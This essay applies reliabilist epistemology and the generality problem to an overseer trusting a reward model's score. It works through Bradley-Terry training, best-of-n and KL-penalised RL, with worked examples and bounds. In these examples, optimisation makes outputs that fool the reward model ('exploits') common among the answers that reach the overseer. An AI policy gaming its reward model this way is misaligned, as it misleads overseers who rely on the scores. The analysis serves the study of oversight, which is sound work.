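# The generality problem for calling a reward model reliable

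## Reward models and reliabilist warrant

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to predict how good people would judge the response to be. Developers of large language models use these scores to train their systems and to pick the best of several answers. Process reliabilism is a theory in epistemology on which a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The theory bears on reward models because a person who cannot judge a response herself may rely on its score, and reliabilism offers an account of when that reliance is justified. However, the theory faces the generality problem. Every belief-forming process belongs to many kinds at once, some reliable and some not, and reliabilists need a way to decide which kind determines whether a belief is justified.

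Suppose an overseer, who decides whether an AI system's output goes into use, asks a language model whether a hospital can safely switch to a new program for calculating drug doses. The answer is forty pages long, mostly analysis of code, and concludes that the hospital can. She cannot follow the code, and nobody on her staff can check it in time. All she has to go on is a high score from a reward model. The developers had tested the reward model on 10,000 answers that were not used in its training and whose quality experts had already settled, and it judged 99% of them correctly. She accepts the answer. Is her belief that the answer is good warranted?

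A physician can reasonably trust a blood test with a 1% error rate without being able to inspect the chemistry. An overseer who trusts a reward model's score is in a similar position, except that the answer may have reached the overseer because it was likely to score well, whereas the blood sample was not selected for being likely to pass the test. How this selection happens depends on where the scores come from and what developers do with them.

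### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are produced during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training procedure that Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide into three steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers collect human feedback on a language model's outputs, fit a reward model that imitates the feedback, and then train the language model, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

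The feedback usually takes the form of comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. People find this far easier than writing a good response from scratch, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes. To get from comparisons to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired choices. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of a person preferring response a to response b depends only on the gap between the two strengths:

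P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of about 4.6 gives 99%. During training, the reward model scores both responses in a pair, and the penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the formula assigns to the choice the person actually made. The penalty is about 0.13 if the preferred response is 2 points ahead and about 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. An algorithm adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs.

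The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A score therefore has no natural zero, and no level at which a response becomes good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on pairs kept out of training, its calibration (how well its probabilities match observed frequencies) and its downstream effects, rather than reading the raw score as an absolute value. An overseer who wants to accept or reject single answers also needs a cut-off above which a score counts as a pass, and someone has to set it by trying it on answers of known quality. In the opening case, 99% of the test answers fell on the right side of the cut-off. This figure is called held-out accuracy, the share of correct verdicts on data that resemble the training data but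 were not used in training.

A 99% success rate is an idealization. In *CHOP* (2026), a study of robot navigation whose reward model scores paths rather than text, the best variant agreed with the human choice on 87.66% of the comparisons used to select it and on 83.01% of a separate test set. Selection may explain some of that drop. Testing a model on the data used to select it overstates its accuracy, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, so careful developers keep a test set that they don't look at until the end. Such a test set gives a sound estimate. With 10,000 answers and a 99% success rate, the sampling error is about a fifth of a percentage point either way. But as Grote and colleagues state explicitly, this guarantee holds only for further answers drawn from the same distribution as the test set.

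Comparisons record which answer people preferred, which may not be the correct one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labelers work under instructions and time pressure, and may favour a longer answer, or a confident one that is wrong. Lambert adds that the preferred response may only be the less wrong of two wrong ones. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A reward model can imitate such judgments perfectly and still be wrong about which answers are good. The opening case sets this problem aside by supposing that the experts judged the test answers correctly, but the generality problem would remain even if every label were perfect.

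### Choosing and training by score

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-n. The policy writes n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user receives the first. Best-of-n does not change the policy. According to Lambert, chat services often use related techniques in their "Pro" tiers, which devote extra computation to each query.

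In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The cycle then repeats with new responses. The people who made the original comparisons need not look at any of these responses, because the reward model's scores replace their judgments.

Without some restraint, the policy can drift into text that scores well but makes no sense, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drift from the score. The penalty is based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To calculate it, developers compare how probable each of the new policy's responses is under the new and starting policies, then average the natural logarithms of those ratios. If training has changed nothing, the result is zero. A response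 whose probability has risen from one in a thousand to one in ten enters the average as the logarithm of 100, about 4.6, so the measure increases when the new policy favours responses that the old one almost never wrote. Best-of-n also has a KL divergence, because keeping only the top response changes the distribution of what users receive even though the model's parameters stay the same. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n.

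By either route, answers reach an overseer because they scored highly. The 10,000 test answers in the opening case were not selected for their scores, and pressure towards high scores can lower the quality of the answers she sees.

### Process reliabilism

Goldman (1979) builds his theory from examples in *What Is Justified Belief?*. Nobody would accept that a belief is justified by processes such as confused reasoning, wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalization, all of which produce error much of the time. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection do justify beliefs, and they mostly produce true ones. Goldman proposes that this difference in reliability explains the difference in justification. On this view, whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. If someone has excellent evidence for a claim but believes it out of wishful thinking, the evidence does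 not justify the belief.

Goldman defines a process as a functional operation that takes certain states as inputs and yields beliefs as outputs. He insists that a process is a type, which can be repeated, and not a token, which is a particular episode of forming a belief, because only types have success rates. The overseer accepts the forty-page answer once and ends up with a true belief or a false one, so that single episode cannot be right 80% of the time. On the common modern definition, which Beddor gives in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (2026), a process is reliable when it yields far more true beliefs than false ones across some relevant set of situations. Nobody has fixed how high the ratio must be. Goldman thinks the ordinary concept of justification is vague on this point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) requires only a success rate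 well above 50%, which may fall short of 100%. Justification also comes in degrees. A good look at a mountain goat thirty yards away justifies a belief more than a glimpse from a great distance does, because beliefs formed from such glimpses are wrong more often.

Goldman's reliabilism is attractive to an overseer because it does not require a believer to be able to state her justification, or even to know that she has one. His example is a person who formed a belief on compelling evidence and has long since forgotten what the evidence was. She could not defend the belief, but it is still justified. The overseer is in a comparable position because she cannot assess the reasons given in the forty pages. If reliabilism is right, that alone does not count against her. Older theories, which Beddor traces back to Descartes, held that justification depends on what a believer can access in her own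 mind. A defender of those theories could still point to the overseer's knowledge of the test results, but her justification would then depend on how strongly those results support a verdict about this answer.

Goldman wrote about human minds, so applying his theory to an overseer's verdict extends it. There is a precedent in computational reliabilism, a position described by Grote and colleagues, which holds that a user may trust an opaque model's outputs if the model has a history of correct ones. Its defenders add safeguards, including formal validation, tests under varied conditions and the judgment of relevant experts.

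A warranted verdict may still be false. If a practice yields true verdicts 99% of the time, about ten of every 1,000 verdicts will be false, and on the simple theory those ten are as warranted as the others because the same process produced them all. If the dosing program turned out to have a fatal bug, that would not by itself show that the overseer was wrong to rely on the score. She could also have been right without warrant, for instance by accepting a sound answer because she liked the prose. Goldman adds that reliability does not justify a belief that the believer would have given up if she had properly used evidence she already had.

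"Warrant" here means, broadly, the standing that makes a verdict properly held, so "warranted" means much the same as "justified". Goldman lists the two words as terms of one family. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga gave "warrant" a technical meaning, roughly whatever turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it. That sense isn't used here because the question about the overseer is not whether she knows that the answer is good.

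### The scoring and the believing

When developers call a reward model reliable, they are describing how often its score falls on the correct side of the threshold. But a score is not a belief, and Goldman restricts the relevant processes, with some hesitation, to events inside the believer's nervous system. On his terms, the reward model is outside the process, as a thermometer is outside its reader's head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong likened a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. But a person who consults a real thermometer adds a second step, which can go wrong even when the instrument works perfectly. She may misread the scale or use an oven thermometer on a patient.

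The process to assess, then, is the overseer's practice of believing the score, which takes in a high score and produces the belief that the answer is good. Strictly speaking, she first forms a belief about what the score is, and Goldman has a separate rule for processes that start from beliefs. Such a process needs only conditional reliability, meaning that its outputs are mostly true when its inputs are true, but the input beliefs must themselves be justified. Her belief about the score usually is, because she simply reads the number off a screen. If she also reasons from the 99%, her belief about that figure becomes an input as well, and she needs to be justified in her belief about what the test measured.

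A reward model's accuracy can be higher or lower than the accuracy of the beliefs people form by relying on its scores. Suppose a reward model correctly scores 99% of short factual answers and 81% of long analyses, and the test set contains equal numbers of each, so the model's held-out accuracy is 90%. An overseer who follows the score only on short factual answers is right 99% of the time. Her colleague uses the same model only for long analyses, which he cannot check himself, and is right 81% of the time. The colleague's habit is more natural, since people have most reason to rely on a score when they cannot judge the answer themselves.

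Other information can widen the gap further. Grote and colleagues separate a model's predictions from the decisions people base on them, and point out that the person deciding is often an expert with her own evidence. An overseer who overrules the score when an answer contradicts something she knows may do better than the reward model, or worse if her knowledge is out of date. In the opening case she has no other evidence, so her verdict follows the score, and whether it is true depends entirely on how the reward model does on the answers that reach her.

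Even so, the 99% does not settle whether her verdict is warranted. The relevant rate is how often verdicts formed in the same way are true, and it is not yet settled what counts as the same way. She believed a high score, but it was also a high score on a long technical answer, and possibly on one that reached her only because best-of-n had picked it for its score. All of these descriptions can be true of the same episode, and the success rate may differ for each. Goldman called the choice of how broadly to describe a process "a critical problem" for his analysis.

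## The generality problem and what a solution must do

Goldman thought that people ordinarily describe belief-forming processes in broad terms, but he could not yet state the principles they follow. Feldman (1985), in *Reliability and Justification*, based an objection on this gap and called it the problem of generality. Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, quotes the argument at length. Feldman's example is his own belief that the day is sunny. The process that produced it belongs to several kinds, including perceptual processes, visual processes and processes that take place on a Wednesday. If the belief was true, the process also belongs to the kind that leads to true beliefs. These kinds have different success rates. Feldman thought the day of the week clearly has no bearing on whether his belief was justified, while the reliability of vision might well have. But the simple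 statement of reliabilism gives no reason to prefer one kind to another.

### One belief, many types

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, work through a similar case in more detail. Smith has good eyesight and knows the common trees. One sunny afternoon she looks out of a window, sees a maple in plain view, and comes to believe there is a maple near the house. Her belief is plainly justified, so reliabilism gives the right answer only if the process that produced it is reliable.

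The process token is a sequence of events. Light travels from the tree to Smith's eyes, signals pass through her brain, and she forms a belief. Conee and Feldman list several types that this one sequence belongs to, including these:

- forming a belief by sight, which seems fairly reliable
- moving from a typically maple-like visual experience to the belief that a maple is near, which seems much more reliable
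- classifying by species a tree that stands behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable

The last description fits because a window pane is a solid, though transparent, obstruction. The list is endless, since a process has as many types as it has properties.

Reliabilism needs to pick out one type for each token, which Conee and Feldman call the relevant type. If a belief were justified whenever at least one of its types was reliable, every true belief would be justified, even a lucky guess, because it belongs to the type "processes that lead to true beliefs", which has a success rate of 100%. If all of a belief's types had to be reliable, the window pane would be enough to make Smith's belief unjustified. Until the theory picks out the relevant type, Conee and Feldman argue, it has no implications about any particular belief. They complain that philosophers often overlook this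 and decide whether a belief is justified by reliabilist standards from a single description of its cause, as someone would by saying that Smith used her eyes and that eyes are reliable.

### Too narrow and too broad

Feldman argued that a poor choice of type can fail in two ways. The first, which he called the single case problem, arises when the description of a process is so detailed that only one episode fits it. The type's success rate is then 100% if the belief was true and 0% if it was false. If every relevant type were this narrow, all true beliefs would be justified and all false ones unjustified. This would remove the difference between being justified and being right, which reliabilism was supposed to preserve.

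Alston replies that this misunderstands the word "reliable". A new thermometer can be reliable although nobody has used it. Reliability is a disposition that depends on how often a process would produce true beliefs over a suitable run of cases, so a type with a single actual instance can have a success rate of 80%. Goldman had already remarked that the single case result assumes that only actual outcomes count, but he thought the ordinary concept of justification was too vague to say whether merely possible outcomes count too. Alston sees no such vagueness in the concept of reliability.

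His reply deals with types that happen to have one instance, but very narrow types cause trouble even when they could have many. Conee and Feldman consider types so specific that they always produce the same belief. If that belief is a mathematical truth, the type produces a true belief every time. A student who reached a theorem through a series of errors would then be as well justified in believing it as the mathematician who proved it.

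Very broad types fail for the opposite reason. If the relevant type for every inference is "inferring", the conclusions of a careful proof and a hasty generalization get the same success rate, and so count as equally justified. Feldman called this the no-distinction problem. It can affect types that don't sound broad, such as Goldman's hasty glimpses. Conee and Feldman point out that a glance into the backyard can thoroughly justify the belief that there is a tree there but gives no justification for a belief about exactly how many leaves it has, so no single success rate for glancing fits both beliefs.

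A rule for choosing the type has to select the right features as well as the right amount of detail. "Classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction" is neither extremely broad nor extremely narrow, but it is still unsuitable because the obstruction made no difference to what Smith could see.

### Three conditions on a solution

Conee and Feldman require a solution to be principled, to sort beliefs in a defensible way, and to remain true to the reliabilist approach. Each condition rules out theories that could meet the other two.

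A solution has to state a general basis for choosing types. Without one, a theorist could choose for each belief a type whose success rate matches her opinion of whether the belief is justified, and since the supply of types is unlimited, she would nearly always find one. Conee and Feldman compare her to someone who claims that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, and who decides which type is suitable after seeing which horse has won. That claim could never be wrong, but it would not help anyone pick a winner. Alston worries that if reliabilists tailor their types to fit prior judgments about which beliefs are justified, something other than reliability may be guiding those judgments. The basis for choosing types may be vague and may give different results in different contexts, because claims about justification may have these features too. It has to identify a type only where there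 is a definite fact about whether the belief is justified.

A general rule can still be absurd. Suppose the relevant type is always the set of processes that occur on the same day of the week. This rule is general and makes no reference to evidence or justification, but it would make a belief Smith forms about the maple on a Wednesday no better justified than any wild guess made that day. Conee and Feldman observe that any rule that picks one type per token yields a version of reliabilism, but that most of these versions are preposterous. The rule has to pick types whose success rates plausibly correspond to how well justified the resulting beliefs are.

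The requirement of staying true to reliabilism excludes theories that are reliabilist only in name. A theory might have only two relevant types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". It is general, and if beliefs based on adequate evidence are mostly true and the others are not, it classifies beliefs much as an evidentialist would, since evidentialists hold that whether a belief is justified depends on the believer's evidence. But the theory sorts beliefs entirely by the quality of the evidence, so its reference to processes adds nothing. Goldman wanted to explain justification in terms that do not presuppose it, such as cause, truth and frequency. A theorist who has to decide what counts as adequate evidence before she can identify the process has given up that aim.

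After reviewing proposals that draw on common sense, psychology and context, Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman later denied that reliabilists need to specify a unique process type for every belief. Other philosophers have replied that rival theories face the same difficulty. But someone who uses a success rate to defend a particular belief still has to say which type of process the rate describes.

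### The type and the range

To calculate a success rate, a reliabilist needs both the relevant type and a range of evaluation, which is the set of situations over which to count the type's successes and failures. Conee and Feldman treat choosing this range as a separate task from finding the type, and they note that the generality problem arises however one chooses the range.

Even when the type is fixed, the success rate depends on which cases are counted. Suppose the type is "identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves", and people who do this are right 96% of the time in summer and 60% of the time in late autumn, when the leaves have withered. Over a range with equal numbers of summer and autumn cases, the success rate is 78%.

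People easily confuse the two questions because one can rewrite a restriction on the range as part of the type. "Identifying a tree by its leaves, counted over summer cases" and "identifying a tree by its leaves in summer" have the same 96% success rate. The questions are still different, because a token has to belong to its type but can occur in circumstances outside the range. Alston, for example, suggests counting over a wide variety of situations that people typically encounter. Suppose Smith's window looks out on a film set full of convincing plastic maples. Her belief is false, and so would be most beliefs formed by looking through that window. On Alston's proposal, though, the success rate of her method still comes from ordinary trees, so her belief may be justified. A philosopher who thinks the film set should count against her disagrees with Alston about the range but can agree with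 him about the type.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Matthew Frise with pointing out that a process, such as believing the weather forecast, can become more reliable over the years. A reliabilist who takes "believing the forecast" as the relevant type must still decide whether the range includes forecasts from twenty years ago.

A type and a range together determine a class of cases, and only then is there a definite success rate to report.

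### Where the process begins

Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, argues that even the process token is hard to identify. To evaluate a belief, reliabilists move from the belief to the token that produced it, and then from the token to a type. Critics had concentrated on the second step. Weatherson illustrates the difficulty with that step using someone who, in 2012, reads in the satirical newspaper *The Onion* that Barack Obama is president, and believes it. The reader is both believing what a newspaper prints, which is very reliable, and believing what *The Onion* prints, which is highly unreliable.

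The move from a belief to a process token can also have more than one result, because a belief may be the end point of several overlapping processes that started at different times. Weatherson illustrates this with a trip from Michigan to a friend's apartment in New York. His last step completes both a short walk from the subway and the whole journey from Michigan. If he is good at finding his way around Manhattan but bad at getting to the airport on time, the walk is a reliable process and the journey isn't. There is then no sensible answer to whether his arrival, as such, resulted from a reliable process.

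Some cases of this kind are easy to handle. Suppose an astrologer predicts that Napoleon will win the 2013 presidential election, and a listener who believes the prediction deduces that there will be an election in 2013. The deduction is valid, but it belongs to a longer process of drawing conclusions from astrology, which is unreliable. Weatherson suggests classifying the final step as deduction from an unreliably formed belief, which makes that step unreliable too. Goldman's requirement that an inference start from justified beliefs gives the same result.

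In Weatherson's harder case, someone trusts a highly reliable device without prior evidence that it is reliable. She reads the display and believes that the device displays p. She then believes p on that basis, and from these two beliefs she concludes that the device was accurate on this occasion. Every step seems reliable, so the reasoning seems to meet Goldman's requirement. But the whole sequence looks like checking an instrument's accuracy by consulting the instrument and trusting it, and Weatherson agrees with the philosopher Hilary Kornblith that this process is unreliable. The conclusion is then the product of a reliable short process and an unreliable long one, which would make it both justified and unjustified.

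This contradiction depends partly on how Weatherson chooses his types. He classifies the middle step as trusting this particular device, but the whole sequence as trusting machines in general. If both are classified by the particular device, the long process is about as reliable as the device, and the contradiction disappears. But then she can justifiably believe that the device was accurate merely by looking at it, which Weatherson considers absurd. So the example does not separate his problem from the older one as cleanly as he suggests. Still, a rule that only matches tokens with types would not settle where a process begins.

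### Reference classes

Philosophers of probability face a similar difficulty, the reference class problem. One can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Many philosophers regard this as a defect of frequentism, the view that probabilities are rates of occurrence within a group. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability face versions of it as well.

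Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use an example about a rodeo. A thousand people attended and only ten paid. The crowd included ten Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred was there, and he is the only person who belongs to both groups. Going by the whole crowd, the probability that he failed to pay is 99%. Going by the Canadians it is about 33%, and going by the Boy Scouts it is 10%. (Taken literally, the figures prove that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, one too many unless somebody appears in both counts, and only Alfred can. Twelve payers instead of ten would repair the example.)

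Alfred's case has the same structure as Smith's. Each belongs to many groups with different rates, and the description of the case does not indicate which group to use. A group can again be too narrow or too broad. An insurer estimating how likely a customer is to die within a year will find nobody identical to her in every respect, while the death rate among all customers reflects nothing particular about her. According to Roth and Tolbert, machine learning does not avoid this problem, because training a model amounts to finding such groups automatically.

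The rate serves a different purpose in each problem. Suppose that 98 of the 100 trees on a street are maples, and that a passer-by who knows nothing about trees tosses a coin to decide whether the one in front of him is a maple. The coin comes up "maple". Going by the street, there is a 98% probability that he is right, but hardly anyone would call his belief justified. A statistician estimating the probability can ignore how he formed the belief, but a reliabilist has to use groups that describe how he formed it. This requirement excludes many otherwise useful reference classes, but not enough of them. The passer-by's process was "deciding by coin toss", but it was also "deciding by coin toss that a tree on this street is a maple", which is right 98% of the time.

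Someone reporting a probability can give the rate for each group, such as 33% among Canadians and 10% among Boy Scouts. But a reliabilist who wants to say whether Smith's belief is justified can't stop at a list of rates, unless she accepts that the answer varies with the context.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem becomes more manageable when people make predictions in bulk. Suppose two models predict whether patients will return to hospital, and for the same 500 patients one gives an average probability of 60% and the other gives 20%. The share who return can be close to at most one of these figures, so the data will show that at least one model is wrong and help to correct it. Once someone checks the cases on which two models disagree, the models cannot both stay consistent with the data and still differ widely about a large share of patients. But Roth and Tolbert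 accept that the problem remains for predictions about a single individual, and a reliabilist needs an answer for each individual belief.

### The overseer's verdict

In the opening case, the process token is the overseer's acceptance of the forty-page answer. The types are the competing descriptions of what she did, such as "believing a high score" and "believing a high score on a long technical answer". A type that covered only this answer would, on a count of actual outcomes, be perfectly reliable if the answer is good and perfectly unreliable if it is not. The type "trusting an instrument" would also cover someone who reads a broken gauge, and would make the two equally reliable. Even with the type fixed, it would be unclear whether the range should be the unselected test answers or answers like the ones that reach her. It is also debatable whether the process began when she read the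 score or earlier, when the policy was writing candidate answers, although Goldman counts only events inside the believer, which would exclude everything before the score reached her. The 99% is the success rate for one class of cases, and a reliabilist who cites it in her defence needs a reason for using that class that is independent of the wish to defend her.

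## How one reward model has a different reliability for each class of cases

The overseer's verdict on the forty-page answer belongs to many classes of cases, and the reward model has a success rate for each. From broad to narrow, the classes include:

- all possible texts
- the held-out test data, meaning answers like the 10,000 in the developers' test
- the outputs of the current policy
- the top-scoring of n outputs from that policy
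- this output alone

The process type, for instance "believing this reward model's score", can stay the same while its success rate changes as we narrow the range of cases we evaluate it on.

The class of all possible texts is too broad to be useful. Language models build text from a fixed vocabulary of short fragments called tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 texts that are 1,000 tokens long, and nearly all are gibberish. A reward model that rejected every text would be right about almost all of them. A good reward model and a worthless one would therefore both be close to 100% reliable, which is Feldman's no-distinction problem.

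The class that contains only this output raises the single case problem. Alston's appeal to possible cases does not help, because a reward model with fixed parameters gives the same text the same score every time. If it is wrong about this answer once, it would be wrong in every possible repetition.

The three classes in between may contain exactly the same texts but differ in how often each text occurs. For example, an answer that fools the reward model might make up one in a million test answers but most of the answers that reach the overseer. Strictly speaking, each of these classes is a probability distribution over texts, and the reward model's success rate on each is the total probability of the texts it judges correctly.

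### A thousand responses

Suppose that 1,000 ordinary responses from a policy include 600 good ones, 390 plainly bad ones and 10 exploits, which are bad outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model passes the good responses, fails the plainly bad ones, and gives the exploits the highest scores. It is right about 990 responses, so its held-out accuracy is 99%, as in the opening case. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that these proportions are the same for every prompt and that the policy writes each response independently.

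Now the developers switch to best-of-n. If none of the n responses is an exploit, the reward model is right about the one it ranks highest, passing it if it is good and failing it if all n are plainly bad. If any of the n is an exploit, an exploit ranks highest and passes. The reward model is therefore right about the selected response with probability 0.99^n, which is 85.1% at n = 16, 36.6% at n = 100 and 0.7% at n = 500. The reward model's parameters have not changed, and it gives every text the same score as before.

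The overseer accepts only answers that pass, so her own success rate is slightly different. Of the 1,000 ordinary responses, 610 pass and 600 of those are good, so "believing a high score" is 98.4% reliable for this class. With best-of-16, the top response fails only if all sixteen are plainly bad, which happens about three times in ten million. So nearly every selected response passes, and her verdicts are right 85.1% of the time.

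Developers still have good reason to use best-of-n. A single random response is good 60% of the time. With best-of-n the chance of a good response is 0.99^n − 0.39^n, because the n responses must include no exploit and must not all be plainly bad. This chance peaks at 94.2% at n = 5 and then declines, and from n = 51 onwards it is lower than for a random response. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a similar rise and fall in experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Between n = 1 and n = 5, the answers improve greatly while the reward model's accuracy on the selected answers drops from 99% to 95.1%, so better answers are not evidence that the scores have become more trustworthy.

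Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. If training raises the share of exploits from 1% to 20% and shrinks the shares of all other responses in proportion, the reward model is correct on 80% of the new policy's responses. If the developers also apply best-of-16 to the new policy, the reward model is correct on only 2.8% of the selected responses.

How much selection harms reliability depends on which mistakes the reward model makes. Another reward model might also have 99% held-out accuracy but make its ten errors per 1,000 on good responses that it scores below all the others. Best-of-16 would return one of those ten only if all sixteen draws came from among them, which has a probability of 10^−32, so this model would be right about practically every selected response.

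The distribution of errors across prompts also matters. Suppose exploits occur on only one prompt in fifty and make up half of the responses to those prompts. The overall error rate is still 1%. Best-of-16 now returns an exploit almost every time on those prompts and never on the others, so the error rate on selected responses is about 2% instead of 14.9%. But for someone who asks one of those questions, the class "selected answers to questions like this one" has a success rate close to zero.

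### What the held-out error guarantees

Held-out accuracy sets limits on how reliable a reward model is on selected outputs, but does not determine it. Let e be the held-out error, which is 1% in the example. Suppose the n responses come independently from the same distribution as the test data.

Best-of-n can return a text only if it is among the n draws. The chance of this is at most n times the text's chance of appearing in one draw, so best-of-n raises the probability of any text at most n-fold. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability, assuming that no two responses have the same score. It is the share of responses that score no higher than the text, raised to the power n, minus the share that score lower, also raised to the power n. If the 1,000 responses are equally likely, best-of-16 raises the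 probability of the highest-scoring one from 0.1% to 1.59%, almost sixteenfold, and reduces that of the lowest-scoring one almost to zero.

Adding up over all the texts that the reward model misjudges gives a limit that one can call the n-fold bound:

error on selected outputs ≤ n × e

At n = 16 the bound is 16%, close to the actual 14.9%. The bound is slightly higher because it counts a batch with two exploits twice. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the same argument for a different error rate, how often a reward model picks the wrong response from a pair.

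The n-fold bound doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which can raise the probability of a text by any factor. A second limit applies to every policy. It depends on the policy's KL divergence K from the test distribution, in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms. Let q be the reward model's error rate on the policy's outputs. Sort all outputs into two bins, one for those the reward model misjudges and one for the rest. Merging outputs into bins can hide differences between two distributions but cannot create any, so the divergence between the binned distributions is at most K:

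q log(q/e) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − e)) ≤ K

Rearranging this gives q log(1/e) ≤ K + h(q), where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). The quantity h(q) is largest when q is one half, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. Replacing h(q) with this maximum and dividing by log(1/e) gives the KL bound:

error on the policy's outputs ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/e)

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) contains the underlying inequality, which holds for any event and any pair of distributions.

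For best-of-n, researchers commonly take K to be log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 at n = 16. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper limit on the true divergence. It is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice, as with long answers. But if a policy has only two possible outputs, each with a probability of one half, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 for any n. The KL bound still holds when K comes from the formula, because overestimating K only makes the bound looser.

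The results for the 1,000-response example are as follows.

| Responses drawn (n) | Actual error on the selected response | n-fold bound | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% | 15% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% | 33% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 16% | 55% |
| 100 | 63.4% | empty | 94% |
| 500 | 99.3% | empty | empty |

A bound is empty once it reaches 100%, since no error rate can be higher. The n-fold bound is empty from n = 1/e, which is 100 here. The KL bound is empty from K = log(1/(2e)), about 3.91 nats, which best-of-n reaches at n = 135. The reward model can still be accurate when both bounds are empty. In the version of the example where the errors are good responses with the lowest scores, it remains almost perfect at n = 500.

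The KL bound is looser than the n-fold bound because it has to cover every policy with the same divergence, including some that are much worse than best-of-16. According to *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026), the highest probability an event can reach within a given divergence is the largest q that satisfies the two-bin inequality. With e at 1% and K at 1.84, that probability is 54.7%. A slightly sharper version of the bound, from *Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics* (2026), has log(1 + 1/e) in the denominator and gives 54.8%, so the bound can hardly be improved if we know only K and e.

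Best-of-16 does better than this worst case because most of its divergence comes from favouring some ordinary responses over others. Only about 0.27 of its 1.84 nats comes from the greater share of exploits. In another policy, all of the divergence could come from producing more exploits. The trained policy described earlier, which writes exploits 20% of the time, has a divergence of 0.43 nats if nothing else about its behaviour changes. That is less than a quarter of best-of-16's divergence, yet the trained policy has a higher error rate. Gao and colleagues warn that very small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter a policy's behaviour while keeping the KL divergence small.

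Making errors rarer lowers the KL bound much less than it lowers the n-fold bound. If developers reduce the held-out error from one in a hundred to one in a million, then at n = 16 the n-fold bound falls from 16% to 0.0016%, but the KL bound falls only from 55% to 18%. For very rare errors, the true worst case is close to K / log(1/e), which falls slowly as e shrinks. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* contrasts this with another family of divergence measures, under which rare events cannot grow nearly as much. This is a weakness of the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning, since a cap on KL divergence still allows a policy to make rare errors common.

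At large divergences, the KL bound requires a held-out error rate too low for any test to establish. Gao and colleagues drew as many as 60,000 responses per prompt, which corresponds to about 10 nats. To guarantee an error rate below 10% for any policy at that distance, the KL bound requires a held-out error rate below one in 10^46. For best-of-60,000 itself, the n-fold bound requires an error rate below one in 600,000, which is demanding but conceivable.

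Both guarantees hold only if e is the true error rate for the distribution from which the optimization starts. If the developers tested the reward model on short factual answers and the policy writes long analyses of code, the n-fold bound doesn't apply to the 99% figure. The KL bound still applies in principle, but K must then measure the policy's distance from the test answers. If the policy writes anything that could never have appeared in the test, K is infinite.

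### Low average error and high regret

An overseer may care less about how often the reward model is wrong than about how much better the selected answers could have been. Researchers call this shortfall "regret". It is the average true quality of outputs from a better policy, called the comparator, minus that of the outputs the selection method returns.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low average error does not by itself keep regret low. For a fixed prompt, the paper assumes that every response has a true reward between zero and some maximum. It defines the reward model's error, ε, as the root-mean-square gap between its score and the true reward over responses from the starting policy. For any ε up to a quarter and any n above a small constant, it constructs a case in which best-of-n has a regret of at least about ε√n, ignoring constant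 and logarithmic factors. With ε at 0.01, this is on the order of 0.1 at n = 100 and 0.5 at n = 2,500.

The construction places the large errors on responses that the starting policy rarely writes. These errors add little to the average error, but when n is large, one of these responses is likely to appear and be selected. The starting policy already writes the comparator's responses reasonably often, so the comparator is an attainable standard.

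The 1,000-response example behaves in the same way. If good responses have a true reward of 1 and bad ones 0, and the comparator is a policy that always answers well, a single random response has a regret of 0.40. Best-of-5 reduces the regret to 0.06, but it rises to 0.63 at n = 100 and 0.99 at n = 500.

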